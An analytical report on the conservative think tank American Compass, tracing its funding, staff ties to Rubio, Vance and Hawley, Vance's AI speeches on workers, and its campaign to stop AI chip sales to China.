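# American Compass and its ties to JD Vance, Josh Hawley, Marco Rubio and other Republicans on technology and AI policy

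## What American Compass is, and its early alliance with Marco Rubio

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington that wants government to steer markets toward the interests of workers, families and domestic industry. Oren Cass, a former Bain executive who was Mitt Romney's domestic policy director in the 2012 presidential campaign, founded it in 2020. It publishes policy papers and the magazine *Commonplace*, offers courses for congressional staff, and runs a membership group for young policy professionals. Dozens of the group's members went to work for the second Trump administration. Its closest allies in office have been Marco Rubio, a Florida senator until he became Secretary of State in January 2025, and JD Vance, an Ohio senator before he became Vice President. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator behind several bills to regulate AI, spoke at American Compass's annual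 dinner in June 2026.

American Compass's ties to Republican politicians are easy to establish, but their effect on policy toward AI and the big technology companies is much harder to determine, partly because the group came late to AI and its allies held many of its views before it existed. Rubio, for example, was making the group's arguments a year before it opened.

### Markets, workers and technology companies

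Cass opposes what he calls market fundamentalism. In American Compass's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), he complained that blind faith in markets had left the right with nothing to offer except tax cuts, deregulation and free trade. The rival view, usually called economic populism, is that Republican policy should put workers and domestic industry ahead of free trade and unregulated markets. In June 2025, Politico described American Compass as the institutional home of that view in Washington.

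According to American Compass's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the group wants a 10% global tariff and an end to permanent normal trade relations with China, the legal status that spares Chinese goods much higher duties. It supports industrial policy, meaning government support or protection for chosen industries. It thinks conservatives should want workers to have organized representation, and it dislikes private equity. It will also consider raising taxes, which probably annoys other Republicans more than its other positions do.

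American Compass has two main worries about large technology companies: monopoly and their effect on children. Gail Slater quoted Cass in her first antitrust address as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, while explaining why conservatives should distrust concentrated economic power. In 2025 American Compass held a summit on age verification with the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy. The group began to address AI that year, mostly as a question about jobs. It held a small dinner on whether AI is "Friend or Foe of the American Worker", and its executive director, Abigail Ball, wrote a New York Post article on AI and white-collar careers. By 2026 its library also included a survey on why Americans are gloomy about AI and a paper on export controls for AI chips, the federal rules that forbid their sale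 to certain countries or require a license for it.

American Compass objects to who gains from new technology and where companies build it, not to technology itself. In 2025 it helped put together the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a set of 27 proposals from four organizations for rebuilding American industry. Cass contributed on taxes that favor innovation, and his policy director, Chris Griswold, contributed on training workers.

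### Money and methods

American Compass is tiny for an organization with this reputation. Its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* shows revenue of $2.64 million, spending of $2.24 million and 13 people employed at some point in the year. Cass told Emily Brooks of The Hill that he liked being "the special forces team" (*This small but influential think tank is charting a controversial course*, 2025).

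More than half of American Compass's money has come from foundations that mostly fund liberal causes. The Hewlett Foundation's *American Compass* (2020) records a first grant of $275,000 in February 2020, for general operating support. In November 2023, The Daily Beast's *Conservative Group Accidentally Reveals Its Secret Donors* named five donors from a tax schedule that the group apparently hadn't meant to publish. Hewlett had given the most, $1,486,000 since 2020. The others were the Omidyar Network of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, the Action Now Initiative of the billionaire John Arnold, the Walton family's foundation, and an obscure company called America Fund LLC. Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a free-market critic, calculated that Hewlett gave $3.76 million from 2020 to 2024, or 40% of all contributions, and that liberal foundations together gave 57%. Hewlett pledged another $1.5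 million in November 2025.

The grants look less directed than critics on the right suggest when they treat these figures as proof that the group is a front. Most are for general support, and where a donor did name a purpose, it was something like tax policy for low-wage workers (Rockefeller, $125,000) or career programs for schoolchildren (Walton). None of the stated purposes concerns AI or technology companies, so the donor lists do little to explain what the group says about either.

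In his founder's letter for 2025, published with American Compass's annual report, Cass laughed off the question of how to get ideas in front of decision-makers: "We just give them a call." The group also lectures to interns and junior staff in the Capitol every summer and takes congressional aides away for weekends. NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank* describes one such weekend on Maryland's Eastern Shore, where a former Trump official ran a mock legislative negotiation and the guests included a senior aide to House Speaker Mike Johnson. American Compass also signs coalition letters, including one with Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation that asked House leaders to put AI chip safeguards into the annual defense policy bill. The Teamsters union and the investment firm BlackRock both sponsored the group's first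 New World Gala, a black-tie dinner held in June 2025.

Cass thinks the membership group may matter more than any of this. It had about 186 members according to the 2024 tax return. In June 2025 he put the number at more than 250, with dozens in the administration and others in senior jobs on Capitol Hill, and by March 2026 it was close to 300. According to the annual report, roughly three dozen people from the wider network, which includes staff and board members, took high-ranking posts in 2025 at the Treasury, State, Commerce, the Federal Trade Commission, the White House science and technology office and elsewhere. That is impressive for a group with a two-million-dollar budget. But American Compass picks members who are enthusiastic about its work and useful as ambassadors, and an ambitious young populist who joined in 2023 might well have landed the same job in 2025 without joining.

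A few people link the group to particular politicians:

- **Chris Griswold** worked for Rubio on the Senate Small Business Committee before he became American Compass's policy director.
- **Michael Needham** sat on the board of American Compass while he was Rubio's chief of staff. In 2024 Politico reported that the group had hired him as its chair, though the tax return for that year lists him as an unpaid director working an hour a week. He then followed Rubio to the State Department as counselor and head of policy planning.
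- **Wells King** was the group's research director. Vance hired him for his Senate office, as *JD Vance's Allied Think Tank Launches Its Victory Tour* (2025), a Politico article, mentions without giving his name. ProPublica's *Wells King* shows that the White House picked him in January 2025 as a special assistant to the president for domestic policy.
- **Jacob Reses** advised Hawley on policy, went to law school, and then ran Vance's staff in the Senate and in the Vice President's office, according to Stanford Law School's *Jacob Reses, JD ’23, Serving as Chief of Staff*. In June 2026 a source told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, for *Jacob Reses, Vance’s Jewish chief of staff, to leave administration* (2026), that he would go at the end of the summer. American Compass now lists him as a distinguished fellow, alongside Slater.

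Staff have moved directly between American Compass and the offices of Rubio and Vance, in both directions. The staff connection to Hawley is weaker. Reses worked for him years before joining American Compass, and none of the four moved directly between his office and the organization.

### Rubio before and after 2020

Rubio credited Cass with inspiring his poverty policies during the presidential primaries in 2015, long before American Compass existed, according to InfluenceWatch's *American Compass*. Rubio was then a conventional free-market Republican, and UnHerd (2019) even called the earlier Rubio a libertarian. His move away from those views became public in 2019, in three steps.

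In February of that year the staff of the Small Business Committee, which Rubio chaired, produced a report called *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry*. Made in China 2025 was Beijing's plan, unveiled in 2015, to overtake the United States in high-value, high-technology sectors. The Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *Rubio Releases Report Outlining China’s Plan for Global Dominance* set out the American answer as more high-value production at home that also employs a lot of people. The tools, as IndustryWeek reported them, were defensive: restrict and tax Chinese investment in the United States, and raise duties on goods from the industries that Beijing was supporting. But the report went further than defense. Hammond (2019), in *Marco Rubio Wants a National Innovation Strategy*, noticed that a Republican committee was suggesting America pursue an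 innovation strategy as ambitious as China's, on top of punishing unfair trade. Of Rubio's work that year this was the part most plainly about technology. (Samuel Hammond is now on American Compass's advisory board, which gives some idea of how small this world is.)

The second step was Rubio's November 2019 speech at the Catholic University of America, *Catholic Social Doctrine and the Dignity of Work*. Drawing on Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labor, Rubio called for a "common-good capitalism". According to the Washington Examiner's *Marco Rubio cites Catholic social teaching in warning US has neglected workers*, he accused conservatives of defending profits and shareholders while neglecting what businesses owe their workers and their country, and liberals of undervaluing work itself. Commonweal's *Common Good or Capitalism* criticized the speech as more slogans than substance.

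In December Rubio took the argument to the National Defense University in *American Industrial Policy and the Rise of China* (2019), which joined the two earlier themes by arguing that the industries China meant to dominate were also the ones that would give Americans dignified work. He concluded that no trade agreement would be enough and that the country needed a "21st-century pro-American industrial policy". A reply in The American Mind, *America's Economic Troubles Are Bigger than China*, objected that he was stretching national security to cover the creation of good jobs and blaming China for too many of the country's problems.

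By the end of 2019, Rubio had already combined technology, China and good jobs into one argument. American Compass existed at most as a legal entity. Its tax return gives 2019 as the year of formation, but its first Hewlett grant came in February 2020. The organization can't have given Rubio these ideas. Cass could have given him some of them, since he had published a book on the same themes, *The Once and Future Worker*, in 2018, and Rubio had been borrowing from him since at least 2015. But that would have been Cass's influence as an author, not the influence of the think tank, which later claimed credit.

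After 2020, Rubio appears to have been the senior partner in his alliance with American Compass. Griswold described the relationship when he introduced Rubio at the 2025 gala, in a recording on Dailymotion. Rubio was the only sitting elected official to sign the group's statement urging conservatives to give workers an organized seat at the table, and he delivered its inaugural lecture on political economy. When the group needed more staff, Griswold said, "his office supplied it." Rubio also has an essay in *The New Conservatives*, the group's 2025 anthology. "I look to American Compass for advice and ideas," he said in a statement that the group printed in *Announcing new hires and initiatives to expand Compass's reach and impact* in 2024, adding that a staggering number of his colleagues did the same.

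Rubio returned to China's plan in 2024 with a second report, this time from his Senate office. Its introduction, which appears in Defense.info's *Report on Chinese Manufacturing Strategy* (2024), considers how China had done as the target year approached. One answer it gives is that foreign criticism had led Beijing to drop the slogan but continue the policy under quieter names. The report again covers high-technology industry and builds on Rubio's own 2019 work, so it would have made sense as a sequel even without American Compass.

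As Secretary of State, Rubio made the broadest version of the case at the gala on June 3, 2025. In Rev's transcript, *American Compass Gala*, he argues that after the Cold War both parties stopped caring where things were made, which gutted factory towns and took away the industrial capacity that had won the Second World War. He said the Japanese admiral who planned Pearl Harbor had thought the attack a mistake because he had seen American factories. Rubio's modern example was rare earths, the minerals used in magnets and electronics. He said plenty of countries have them, but China spent decades cornering the processing, and private firms can't compete with a state that will forgo profit until it controls the market. He added that nearly every leading-edge industry has a similar weak point, and that some of these were already limiting American diplomacy. He proposed bringing production home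 where possible and otherwise spreading it among more countries.

In the speech, Rubio proposed no new program and did not mention AI, although his argument about processing rare earths could easily apply to making chips. He also paid American Compass his strongest tribute to date, thanking it for "providing the material that allowed us to build public policy". He said nobody else was talking about these issues at the time, though he had talked about them himself in 2019.

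### Objections from both sides

Free-market conservatives mostly say that American Compass isn't conservative. Interns from Americans for Tax Reform stood outside one of its Capitol Hill events in 2024 with leaflets likening Cass to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. David McIntosh, the president of Club for Growth, said the same year that American Compass would never be "a legitimate voice in Republican policy circles". The Capital Research Center called the labor plans of Rubio and American Compass worse than half-baked, arguing that unions supply the cultural left with rank-and-file activists, so conservatives who strengthen unions help their opponents.

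Cass told Brooks that some of these critics, scholars at the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, are thoughtful people with principled disagreements, while others are "closer to lobbying firms" and don't use evidence. He also said the attacks were plainly not working.

The results are debatable. In 2025 Cass pushed for a higher top income tax rate in the Republican tax bill, but the final bill left it out, which McIntosh called a failure. In his founder's letter, Cass concedes the loss but says the group "won the war", since the President and the Treasury Secretary had voiced support for taxing high earners more and over a dozen Republican senators had voted for an amendment to do it. He also cites an opponent, Grover Norquist, the head of Americans for Tax Reform, who named Cass as the outside figure pushing Trump on the idea. Norquist's account is better evidence than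 a friend's praise, but he had his own reasons for blaming an outsider, and it shows at most that Cass got a hearing.

Critics on the left say the group's pro-worker program is insincere. People's World's *With American Compass think tank, MAGA dons a pro-worker disguise*, by an organizer for the Communist Party's labor commission, calls the group a tool of employers. Its main evidence is the group's support for works councils, which it sees as company unions under another name, and for a wage-linked family benefit that it says would let Walmart and Amazon keep paying poverty wages. The comparison with Mussolini's labor charter is hard to take seriously, but the point about the family benefit is a standard worry about wage subsidies and deserves an answer. The Daily Beast made a related case based on Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term. An American Compass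 adviser wrote the plan's labor chapter and thanked Cass for his input, and critics said the chapter would cut overtime pay and make it harder for gig workers to organize.

Cass seems to have put less effort into this side. His general reply, in the founder's letter, is that the group acts in good faith and tells the truth "regardless of whose 'team' likes it". The Teamsters' sponsorship lends that claim some support, as does the advisory board membership of David Rolf, who founded a large local of the service employees' union. A July 2025 American Compass paper by Daniel Kishi attributes labor's decline partly to the distance between unions' politics and those of the workers they hope to recruit, which a union organizer could read as friendly advice or as an excuse.

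### What would count as influence

The group's admirers and both sets of critics assume that it has power. There are several kinds of evidence for this, some stronger than others.

The most common evidence of a tie is that a politician makes the same argument as American Compass, but this proves little. Rubio's 2019 speeches closely match the think tank's arguments, yet the speeches came first. Even when American Compass published first, it and the politician may both have drawn on the same book or reacted to the same factory closures.

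Personal contact is better evidence of influence, because it shows how an idea could have passed from one group to the other. But people hire those who already agree with them. Rubio's office and American Compass swapped staff because they were working on the same project, and Griswold could just as easily have brought Rubio's ideas to the think tank as brought its ideas to Rubio.

When an official publicly thanks American Compass, or a committee calls one of its staff as a witness, the politicians have at least heard the group's argument. They may also have already decided what to do and wanted an ally to support it in public. Thanks at a gala are easy to give, and Rubio didn't mention a specific bill when he thanked the group.

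Matching text comes closest to proof of influence. If a bill contains an unusual definition, threshold or mechanism from an earlier American Compass paper, and no other group had proposed it, coincidence is a poor explanation. The dates matter most. According to American Compass's 2025 annual report, an executive order in March 2025 put into effect much of a policy brief from earlier that month on using the Defense Production Act to finance critical-mineral mining. With so little time between them, the order may well have been in draft before the brief came out. The same report presents the April 2025 tariffs as the White House doing "just that" after an American Compass paper on trade, but the passage it quotes from the paper describes reciprocal tariffs as "proposed by the current administration".

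## Vance's AI speeches and American Compass's ideas about workers

JD Vance, like Rubio, was talking to Oren Cass before American Compass opened. In American Compass's (2025) transcript of its June 2025 gala, Vance recalls that one of the first times he met Rubio, perhaps the very first, was in a Senate conference room with Cass and Mike Needham, Rubio's former chief of staff. Vance gives no date for the meeting, but he was presumably not yet a senator. He also recalls discussing with Cass, about five years before the gala, whether any donors would fund the think tank Cass wanted to start.

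Vance called Cass's 2018 book, *The Once and Future Worker*, "among the most important I've ever read", according to *Oren Cass*, a biography page from the Karsh Institute at the University of Virginia. The book argues that policy should put good work ahead of cheap goods. Cass probably shaped how Vance thinks about work, though partly as an author and a friend, much as with Rubio. At the gala, Cass described Vance as an intellectual who had helped to form these ideas and used to argue over them in bars late at night.

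As far as Vance described them, those early conversations were about trade and industry. He gave his views on AI later, in speeches that began three weeks after he became Vice President.

### The Paris speech

On February 11, 2025, Vance addressed heads of government and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Earlier summits, in Britain and South Korea, had focused on safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). He made four points.

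Vance began with American dominance, saying the United States would remain the world's "gold standard" in AI and the partner of choice for other countries. He said the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in America with chips designed and made there. He also promised to protect those chips from theft and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. These promises matter for the later argument over chip sales to China. He warned that countries that bought subsidized technology from authoritarian governments were letting those governments into their information infrastructure.

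Vance then argued that regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He singled out two European laws: the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle online content, and the GDPR, a privacy law whose compliance costs he said were crushing smaller firms. He also made the more populist argument that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules are often the ones that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the companies.

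Vance's third point was that American AI must be free of ideological bias. He mocked image generators that portrayed George Washington as black and promised that American systems would never restrict citizens' free speech.

The fourth was a "pro-worker growth path" for AI. Vance said AI would never replace human beings. Almost all of its most immediate uses, in law, medicine and manufacturing, would supplement people's work, and he expected workers to share in the gains through higher wages and better benefits. He said a workforce trained to use AI, together with tighter immigration, would bring back some of the jobs companies had sent abroad. Schools would teach students to supervise AI tools. Government, business and "labor organizations" had an obligation to work together on this, and the administration would guarantee American workers "a seat at the table" in major federal policy decisions.

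Another passage sounds a lot like Rubio. In the *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* by lmmx (2025), Vance says he is most excited that AI depends on the physical economy, including power plants and chip factories, after twenty years in which innovation meant people staring at screens. He compares AI's promise to the steam engine's.

More than 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

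### What matches American Compass, and what doesn't

The most obvious similarity between Vance's speeches and American Compass's ideas is the phrase "seat at the table", which is so common in labor politics that Vance could easily have picked it up elsewhere. The American Compass statement that Rubio signed as a senator asked for an "organized" seat, but Vance left out that word, which other Republicans object to. American Compass wants workers to have standing representation in dealing with their employers, whereas Vance offered them a hearing in Washington and didn't say who would speak for them.

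The reference to labor organizations is better evidence of common ground, because few Republicans would have named unions as partners in a speech against regulation. The promise of American-made chips also fits, since it implies the kind of industrial policy the group supports. So does the emphasis on training, which was Chris Griswold's subject in the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, though politicians of every kind promise training.

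Much of the rest of the speech reflected views common on the right. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from a free-market think tank that shares little of American Compass's economics, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the move from safety to opportunity and noted that the Chamber shared Vance's concerns about excessive regulation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a column for the conservative Daily Signal, liked that the speech took on the European Union, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party. The themes that Miles Brundage listed in *Emergency blog post* as more or less expected did not include workers. They were discouraging overregulation, stressing the benefits of AI, American leadership, and worry about Big Tech and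 authoritarian governments imposing their values.

Parts of the speech conflict with American Compass's views. Vance was in Paris partly to defend the big technology companies, which the group distrusts, from foreign regulators. He acknowledged only in passing that protecting children from online predators is a legitimate aim.

The deeper conflict is about wages. Vance expected AI to raise workers' pay by making them more productive. Cass rejects that kind of faith in markets and wants organized labor to give workers some leverage when the gains are divided. In Paris, Vance said the administration would "fight for policies" to share the gains, but he described only training and immigration limits in any detail.

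The dates also make it unlikely that Vance took his position on AI directly from American Compass. He spoke six weeks into 2025, the year the group first took up AI, so it had little or no AI policy for him to copy. He could still have applied its general view of workers to AI himself.

### Two readings of the promise to workers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cheered Vance's attack on European rules and safety regulation, then went looking for the interventions hidden in the rest. It found several. The chip promise hinted at large tariffs and industrial policy, and within days of the speech President Trump announced that he would go ahead with tariffs on semiconductors. A role for unions in AI decisions could produce red tape that stopped automation. (Cato says Vance promised to center labor unions in those decisions, which is stronger than what he said. He promised the seat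 to workers, and mentioned labor organizations separately as partners.)

Cato objected most to the pledge on ideological bias. A government can only ensure that AI is free of bias by writing rules for what models say or by pressuring the companies that make them. Cato argued that every model has some slant, and that customers are better served by choosing among competing slants than by an official standard of objectivity. Such a standard would also slow releases and make foreigners suspect American models of carrying propaganda, as many already suspected the Chinese model DeepSeek. The objection is hard for Vance to answer because he had just spent several minutes arguing that governments shouldn't police information.

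Brad Littlejohn's *An America First agenda for AI?*, in the Christian news magazine WORLD, presented the same mixture of freedom and intervention as a virtue. Littlejohn read Vance as separating bad regulation, which coddles consumers or controls what they may read, from good regulation, which treats adults as producers and helps them work. He argued that keeping the promise to workers would require closing off uses of AI that simply destroy jobs, steering innovation toward uses that draw on human skill, and spending public money strategically.

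WORLD identifies Littlejohn as American Compass's director of programs and education. That makes his column the closest thing to a response from the group, though he wrote it as a columnist and the biography beneath it may be more recent. His program goes well beyond the speech, in which Vance did not propose closing off any use of AI. Littlejohn was telling Vance what he would have to do to keep his word, so the column is not evidence that Vance adopted a think tank's plan.

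Littlejohn also had doubts. He wanted much more on children, since a twelve-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework is in a different position from a programmer who uses it to write code. He also couldn't tell whether Vance saw American dominance in AI as a matter of national security or of profit. Security would require the government to put the national interest ahead of the market, and he wondered whether an administration with technology executives lining up outside the Oval Office was ready to do that.

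### Workers and technologists

Vance addressed the tension on March 18, 2025, at the American Dynamism Summit, a Washington conference run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most of his audience belonged to the tech right, the investors, founders and officials allied with the administration who want rapid AI development with little regulation. A journalist had written that Vance's Paris speech exposed a split between techno-optimists and populists. Vance replied as "a proud member of both tribes" that the conflict was overstated (Vance 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*).

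Vance argued that globalization rested on two mistakes. First, leaders in rich countries assumed that they could keep the design work and send the manufacturing abroad. But designers and manufacturers share knowledge and sometimes employees, so the countries that made things gradually got good at designing them too. The second mistake was relying on cheap labor, which Vance called a drug. A company that can cut costs by moving to a poorer country or hiring low-wage immigrants has less reason to invent a better process, so productivity and wages stagnate. In his view, cheap labor therefore hurts workers and innovators, and a policy that takes it away from companies helps both.

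This argument is close to American Compass's case for tariffs, and it works well for a car factory. Vance's example was tariffs combined with robotics and cheaper energy, which would let a smaller number of highly productive Americans compete with many low-paid foreign workers.

This argument works less well for AI. Vance said it is good when companies innovate because they lack cheap labor, just after mentioning that a higher minimum wage leads McDonald's to install more kiosks. The kiosk raises productivity, but the cashier may not benefit. If AI can do a job for less than any person would accept, then innovation and cheap labor become the same thing, and the two tribes want different outcomes. Vance answered with the example of cash machines. He said they had made bank tellers more productive, and that more people now work in financial customer service, for higher pay, than when the machines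 arrived. That is a fair reply to people who think every new machine destroys jobs. But a cash machine does only one part of a teller's work, and Vance gave no reason to expect the same result from a technology that might do most of it.

Vance plainly felt this worry himself. He described a Silicon Valley dinner in about 2016 or 2017 where he said that even if the economy could replace people's lost wages, it would destroy something dignified about work. The head of a multibillion-dollar company told him that immersive digital gaming would fill the gap. Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave. Of his remarks on technology that spring, this comes closest to Cass's book. Vance also quoted Pope John Paul II on work, so he had Catholic sources for the same idea.

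He then listed tariffs, the crackdown on illegal immigration, cheaper energy, and tax breaks for equipment, research and new factories. American Compass would claim the tariffs as its own idea, but almost any Republican administration of the last forty years could have proposed the tax breaks.

Cass raised the speech with Vance at the gala on June 3. Cass agreed that labor and technologists need not be in conflict, but said, "In practice, that can still be hard," and asked where Vance saw the best chance to bring them together.

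Vance answered by talking about manufacturing. He said countries that make advanced drugs are getting better at inventing them. He also said the White House had been studying a product, which he didn't name, whose supply a trading partner could cut off. When he asked investors and company heads what it would take to make it in America, they talked about tariffs and capital but kept returning to the shortage of skilled workers, because the skills had moved abroad with the factories. His example shows that innovators need workers, at least in that industry, but it doesn't show the conflict between the two sides that Cass had asked about. Cass then moved on to universities.

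AI did not come up in the conversation. Vance talked about trade, drugs, munitions, Harvard and the training of craftsmen, in which he expected unions to have a big role. He mentioned Big Tech once, in a story about a 2021 speech in Ohio where he had called for antitrust action. A listener told him afterward that the companies' executives should go to prison instead of the companies being broken up.

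Vance told Cass to keep going because American Compass's work "really has influenced my thinking", and that of several others in the administration. There is no reason to doubt him, but he was answering a question about trade and reindustrialization, so it would be a stretch to count the remark as evidence about his AI policy.

### Vance on AI in 2026

By 2026 Vance sounded more anxious about AI. In May he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. In September he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, Axios). He was uneasy about a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and thought that asking AI for marital advice was "kind of satanic". Lotz contrasted these remarks with the administration's support for deregulation and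 data centers.

*J.D. Vance, Ownership Advocate* (Hand, 2026), a July newsletter, quotes Vance at length, including on work. He recommends Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labor, which looked for a middle way between child labor and socialism, and says that part of the answer was to give workers "a sort of say in what's going on". He thinks the same is true of AI, which he expects to create a great deal of wealth. If all of it goes to one group, he says, and some people can't buy a home while another man owns 35 mansions, the result will be communism.

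Here Vance drops the assumption from Paris that higher productivity will raise wages by itself. He now holds that someone has to make sure the gains are shared, and that workers should have some power over how. This is much closer to American Compass's position than anything in the Paris speech. Rubio took the same idea from the same encyclical in 2019, and Vance, a Catholic, credits the Pope. American Compass may have made the idea easier for a Republican to voice, but Vance didn't need the group to find it.

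Vance had not become an advocate of regulation. In mid-September he rejected calls to slow AI development and described the companies' own requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He had made the same argument about self-interested incumbents in Paris. In a Salon opinion piece, *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) dismissed his skepticism as a half-hearted act for the next presidential race. Ambition may well explain the timing, but if Vance remembered the Silicon Valley dinner accurately, it suggests that his worry about work is older than the campaign.

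On December 1, 2026, a month after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, Vance told his party in a speech at Samford University in Alabama to "stop licking our wounds" and deal with economic insecurity (ABC News, *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Vance Embraces Economic Populism as Solution to GOP's Political Woes* (2026) connected the speech to his possible run in 2028. According to RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, he also warned that AI, despite its economic benefits, could produce extreme inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves (*Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"*, 2026). Less than two years earlier, in Paris, he had said that industry leaders who talked about AI replacing workers were missing the point.

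### What became of the promise

The labor policy that followed Paris was modest. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Vance had mentioned in the speech, directed the Labor Department to set up a hub for research on how AI affects jobs. It also encouraged training in AI, and retraining for people who lose work to it. These steps are sensible and fit what Vance said about having the best-trained workforce in the world. But they fall far short of the promised seat at the table, and even further short of the limits on job-destroying uses that Littlejohn thought the promise required.

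*J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, found it unclear how his ideas would become policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine he wasn't surprised by the lack of a plan, since no country seemed to have a thought-out one for AI's effects on the labor force. That is a reasonable defense of the administration, but unlike most other governments, it had guaranteed its workers a place in the decisions.

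Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of press coverage, lists several economic proposals from the speech, including a cap on credit card interest, a tax credit for family caregivers, health subsidies paid directly to individuals, and an expansion of Trump Accounts, the government-backed savings accounts for children. The commentator Ben Shapiro complained that the speech mirrored Democratic priorities, and free-market conservatives make the same complaint about American Compass. Some of these measures might help a person who had lost a job to AI, but none deals with how employers use it. The only AI law in Semblen's list concerns Vance's third point in Paris. At Samford, he said that the people who build the most powerful models are overwhelmingly secular and progressive, and he asked Congress to protect free speech from the results.

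## The campaign to stop AI chip sales to China

In Paris, Vance promised to keep dangerous AI capabilities from adversaries. Within a year the administration was preparing to license powerful Nvidia chips for sale to China, and American Compass was asking Congress to stop the sales. This campaign is the best-documented part of the group's work on AI legislation, because its policy paper, two coalition letters and testimony can be compared with the text of several bills. In the campaign, American Compass also opposed an administration in which many of its members and allies work.

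### The chips and the administration's changes of mind

AI chips are processors, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, that do enormous numbers of calculations at once. Developers need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model, and more to run it for customers. A country short of chips will therefore struggle to build the best AI and to use it widely.

Export controls on these chips are feasible because Washington has to restrain or persuade only a handful of firms. Three American firms do more than 75% of advanced chip design, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures 80 to 90% of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

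After the Biden administration restricted AI chip sales to China, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for that market. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China as well. That summer it let the sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, the line that Congress later set out to ban.

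In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology, while holding back the best ones. American Compass centered its paper on attacking that idea.

### "Stop Selling the Rope"

In late 2025, American Compass published *Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. The title comes from a line, usually credited to Lenin, about capitalists selling the rope that will hang them. The paper calls for ending all sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

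American Compass begins its argument with the period just before China joined the World Trade Organization, when the Clinton White House and some 200 technology executives predicted that American firms would help build China's information networks and shape its development. The firms did help build the networks, and according to American Compass, China then followed the same four steps in one industry after another: acquire the technology, make it at home, dominate the world market with subsidies, and use that dominance as a weapon. China now has over 80% of the solar panel market, 75% of lithium-ion battery production and 90% of rare earth processing, and Huawei leads the world in 5G equipment. Rubio had made much the same argument in his reports on Chinese industry, but without discussing chips.

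The analogy fits chipmaking equipment better than it fits chips. In solar panels and batteries, China gained factories, processes and trained workers. The buyer of a finished Nvidia chip learns much less about how to make one. For chips, American Compass relies mainly on a different argument, that imports would sustain Chinese AI companies until Chinese chips were good enough. It argues that Beijing wants its own chip industry for strategic reasons and would keep building one however many chips it could buy. The group adds that even American cloud companies are designing their own chips to avoid depending on Nvidia, and asks why the Chinese Communist Party would be less careful.

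The figures on chip output are the most striking part of the paper:

- **China** made about 500,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and about 800,000 in 2025, of which some 650,000 were the better model, the 910C. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected only 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C in 2026, because China was short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor.
- **The United States** produced the equivalent of 3.67 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2025. American Compass counts each B300 as roughly five 910Cs, which makes about 18 million.

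On those numbers America out-produced China by more than 20 to one. The multiplier of five is open to question, since the paper also cites an estimate that 300,000 of the 910C would match 100,000 of Nvidia's slightly older B200. But a multiplier of three still gives 11 million against 800,000. A bigger caveat is that most of this "U.S. production" is American-designed chips made in Taiwan. American Compass doesn't mention this in the paper, which is odd for an organization devoted to domestic industry. The gap in installed computing power is smaller, with about 75% of the world's total in the United States and 14% in China.

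American Compass also argues that sales to China come at American customers' expense. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out", so a chip shipped to China could be one an American company doesn't get.

As evidence of Chinese demand, the American Compass paper cites 700,000 orders for the H20 after the ban ended, but its source, an article in The Information, was headlined on Beijing telling companies to halt their orders. That instruction supports the view that China will never let itself become dependent on American chips. It also suggests that Beijing was already blocking some of the sales that a ban would stop.

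The paper makes five recommendations:

1. Ban sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese entities, including remote use of chips in other countries.
2. Ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, and use American law to stop allied firms from selling it too.
3. Give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The profits from three reported smuggling cases came to more than double its annual budget for that enforcement.
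4. Require controlled chips and equipment to have some means of verifying where they are.
5. Set up a secure channel for whistleblowers who know about smuggling.

The ban in the first recommendation would cover every data-center chip, and any other chip above certain limits. One limit is a score of 4,800 for total processing performance, the government's measure of raw speed, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Another is a memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of memory, of more than 1.4 terabytes per second. The H20 shows why both limits matter. It scores only about 2,370 on processing, but its memory bandwidth of around 4 terabytes per second makes it very useful for running trained models.

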